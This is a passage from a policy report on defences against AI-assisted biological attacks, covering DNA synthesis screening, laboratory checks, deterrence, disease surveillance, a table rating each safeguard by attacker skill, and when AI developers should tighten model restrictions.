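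American screening rules remain incomplete. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that screen their orders, but a May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, observes that screening "does not bind the full private market". GovAI was still calling for mandatory screening in April 2026.

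The lists also need updating as biology advances. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists won't be enough once people can design new organisms fairly easily, although it says this is well beyond current AI. Researchers have already found AI-designed variants that screening tools didn't reliably detect, and ScholarPeer reports that they then patched the gap. Screening companies will probably have to keep making such repairs.

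There is no good measure of how many attackers screening stops, because someone who gives up before placing an order leaves no record. The case for screening is that many projects need physical materials, no matter how good the AI's advice is.

### Laboratory checks and intelligence work

Laboratory personnel checks guard against insiders, whom other safeguards tend to let through. A laboratory can examine people's backgrounds before giving them access to dangerous agents, keep assessing their reliability, and require two people to be present for sensitive work. In 2002, after the anthrax letters, the US Congress required security checks for people with access to listed pathogens and toxins.

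These measures are aimed mainly at experts and technicians, and do nothing about a novice working at home. They also depend on colleagues noticing and reporting unusual behaviour, a point on which Olvera's two specialists disagreed. Strict rules can slow honest work, so it makes sense to reserve them for laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents.

Automated laboratories need to check their customers in a similar way. If a company's robots do the physical work, its staff may be the only trained people who see the whole project. GovAI therefore lists oversight of remotely operated laboratories among the physical controls that become more important as AI improves.

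Police and intelligence agencies can look for signs of an attack outside the laboratory, such as threats, unusual purchases or contacts with extremist groups. Groups are usually easier to find than people working alone because their members have to communicate and recruit. Even the fear of police can interrupt a plot, as it did with Aum Shinrikyo.

AI could make investigators' work harder by reducing the number of people a plot requires. It could also make skill a less useful clue. In computer crime, Anthropic says sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do work that once required a skilled team. That hasn't happened in biology, where the physical work remains a barrier. But investigators shouldn't rule out a serious plan just because a suspect lacks a doctorate.

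### Deterring governments

A state can employ specialists, build its own laboratories and train or modify its own models. Restrictions may slow its work but are unlikely to stop a determined programme. Other governments can try to persuade the state's leaders that an attack would fail, or that those responsible would be identified and punished.

Deterrence depends on attribution, or working out who carried out an attack. The anthrax letters and the Oregon poisonings showed how difficult this can be. Threats of retaliation will have less effect on a government that expects its attack to pass for a natural outbreak.

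According to ScholarPeer, RAND found that some attackers, including ideologically driven non-state groups, are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Someone who expects to die in an attack may not care about punishment. Deterrence might discourage a government from running a weapons programme, but it can't prevent an accidental release from one.

### Disease surveillance and countermeasures

Public health agencies can reduce the damage from an attack by detecting an outbreak early and responding with tests, treatments and vaccines. These measures lower D in the expected-harm sum for every skill group. They also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they are useful even if AI never enables an attack.

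War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that it can't invent a completely new one or remove attackers' need for supplies. If so, preparing for known viruses would cover much of the near-term risk.

Preparation for known viruses would help less against an unusual agent made by a skilled team, and it can't save the first people infected. Disease surveillance also does little against a chemical attack, which may kill within minutes. The Belfer Center considers American outbreak detection too reactive, so it could be improved considerably.

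### How the safeguards fit each group

The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments above, since nobody has measured how most of these safeguards perform against real attackers.

| Safeguard | Novice | Intermediate-skill actor | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Strong for explicit requests | Moderate | Weak for ordinary-looking research |
| Account monitoring | Strong over a long project | Moderate to strong | Moderate, but intent is hard to judge |
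| Verified access | Strong | Strong for people without an institution | Weak against trusted insiders |
| Limits on open-weight models | Strong if no similar model is available | The same | Moderate, and weaker against states |
| DNA synthesis screening | Strong where suppliers apply it | Moderate to strong | Weak for people with legitimate access |
| Laboratory personnel checks | Little effect | Useful for technicians | Moderate, and aimed at insiders |
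| Intelligence work | Moderate, but loners are hard to find | Moderate | Moderate, and better against groups |
| Deterrence | Weak | Weak | Potentially strong for states |
| Surveillance and countermeasures | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage, but less for new agents |

Attackers with intermediate skill are a particular problem for filters. They know enough to ask better questions than a novice, but may still lack the institution and materials an expert has. Customer screening and verified access are probably more reliable against them than a model's judgement of each question.

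### When should stricter safeguards start?

A developer that waits for proof that a model makes novices dangerous may act too late on expert uplift, since experts may benefit first. But acting as soon as the model helps experts may restrict useful research long before novices can use the model to cause harm.

The best argument for waiting is that restrictions immediately deprive scientists of help with vaccines and treatments, while the security benefit is uncertain. Active Site's trial left it unclear whether AI helps novices much in the laboratory. Filters are also best suited to stopping novices. If a model helps only experts, blocking more biology questions may inconvenience thousands of honest scientists without stopping a well-placed attacker. This argument therefore favors basing the threshold for restrictions on how much a model helps novices.

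The best argument for acting on expert uplift is that proof about novices will come late. A conclusive trial would need far more people than Active Site recruited, and developers may release several new models before it ends. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest safeguards in RAND's strategy would take more than four years to build, so a government that waited for clear evidence could spend years without them. Experts could also cause more harm per attack than novices.

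Anthropic chose a threshold between these two. It activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic STEM backgrounds, though it hadn't shown that the model would. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic now treats several models as having passed this lower threshold, so it assesses new models mainly on whether they can replace or speed up experts.

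When a developer should act depends partly on how easily it can reverse the decision. Fable 5's biology filter frustrated scientists, but Anthropic loosened it within about two months of launch, and they could regain access as the filter improved. Developers can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so they should need less evidence of danger to delay its release than to keep a hosted model's filters in place for years.

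If a model mainly helps experts, developers should first expand verified access, monitoring and checks on institutions. Broader refusals make more sense when the model gives useful step-by-step help to people with little training. Choosing safeguards this way avoids much of the trade-off between protecting the public and supporting research, though trusted insiders would still pose a risk.

### Measures worth having under either view

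Righetti's model helps show which measures are useful regardless of which group turns out to be more dangerous. If better screening stopped 80% of otherwise successful releases by people without biology doctorates and none by people with them, it would reduce today's total risk by about 25%, because Righetti attributes most of that risk to people with doctorates. In his scenario with very helpful AI, the same screening would reduce the total risk by about 66%. A response that halved the deaths from each epidemic would halve expected deaths in both cases.

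Disease surveillance and countermeasures are therefore the safest investment. DNA screening is also worthwhile under either view, because it could prevent some attacks now and would matter much more if novices became capable of carrying them out. It should be only a modest burden on most scientists if suppliers can quickly approve routine orders from known institutions.

Better attribution would help police find individual attackers and make threats to retaliate against states more credible. Developers should keep enough records to investigate misuse and have a lawful way to share serious warnings, with limits that protect ordinary users' privacy. They should also test open-weight models before release, which is far less burdensome than restricting every model and lets them withhold a dangerous one.

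Verified access deserves early investment too, even from people who doubt that current models pose much risk. A developer with a working system can restrict a dangerous ability without taking it away from every scientist. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) adds a simpler priority, enforcing existing controls on materials and equipment.

Countries will need to coordinate some of these measures. RAND warns that several of its proposed safeguards lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. An attacker may use a foreign supplier or download a foreign model, and an outbreak that begins in a country with poor surveillance may spread widely before other countries notice.
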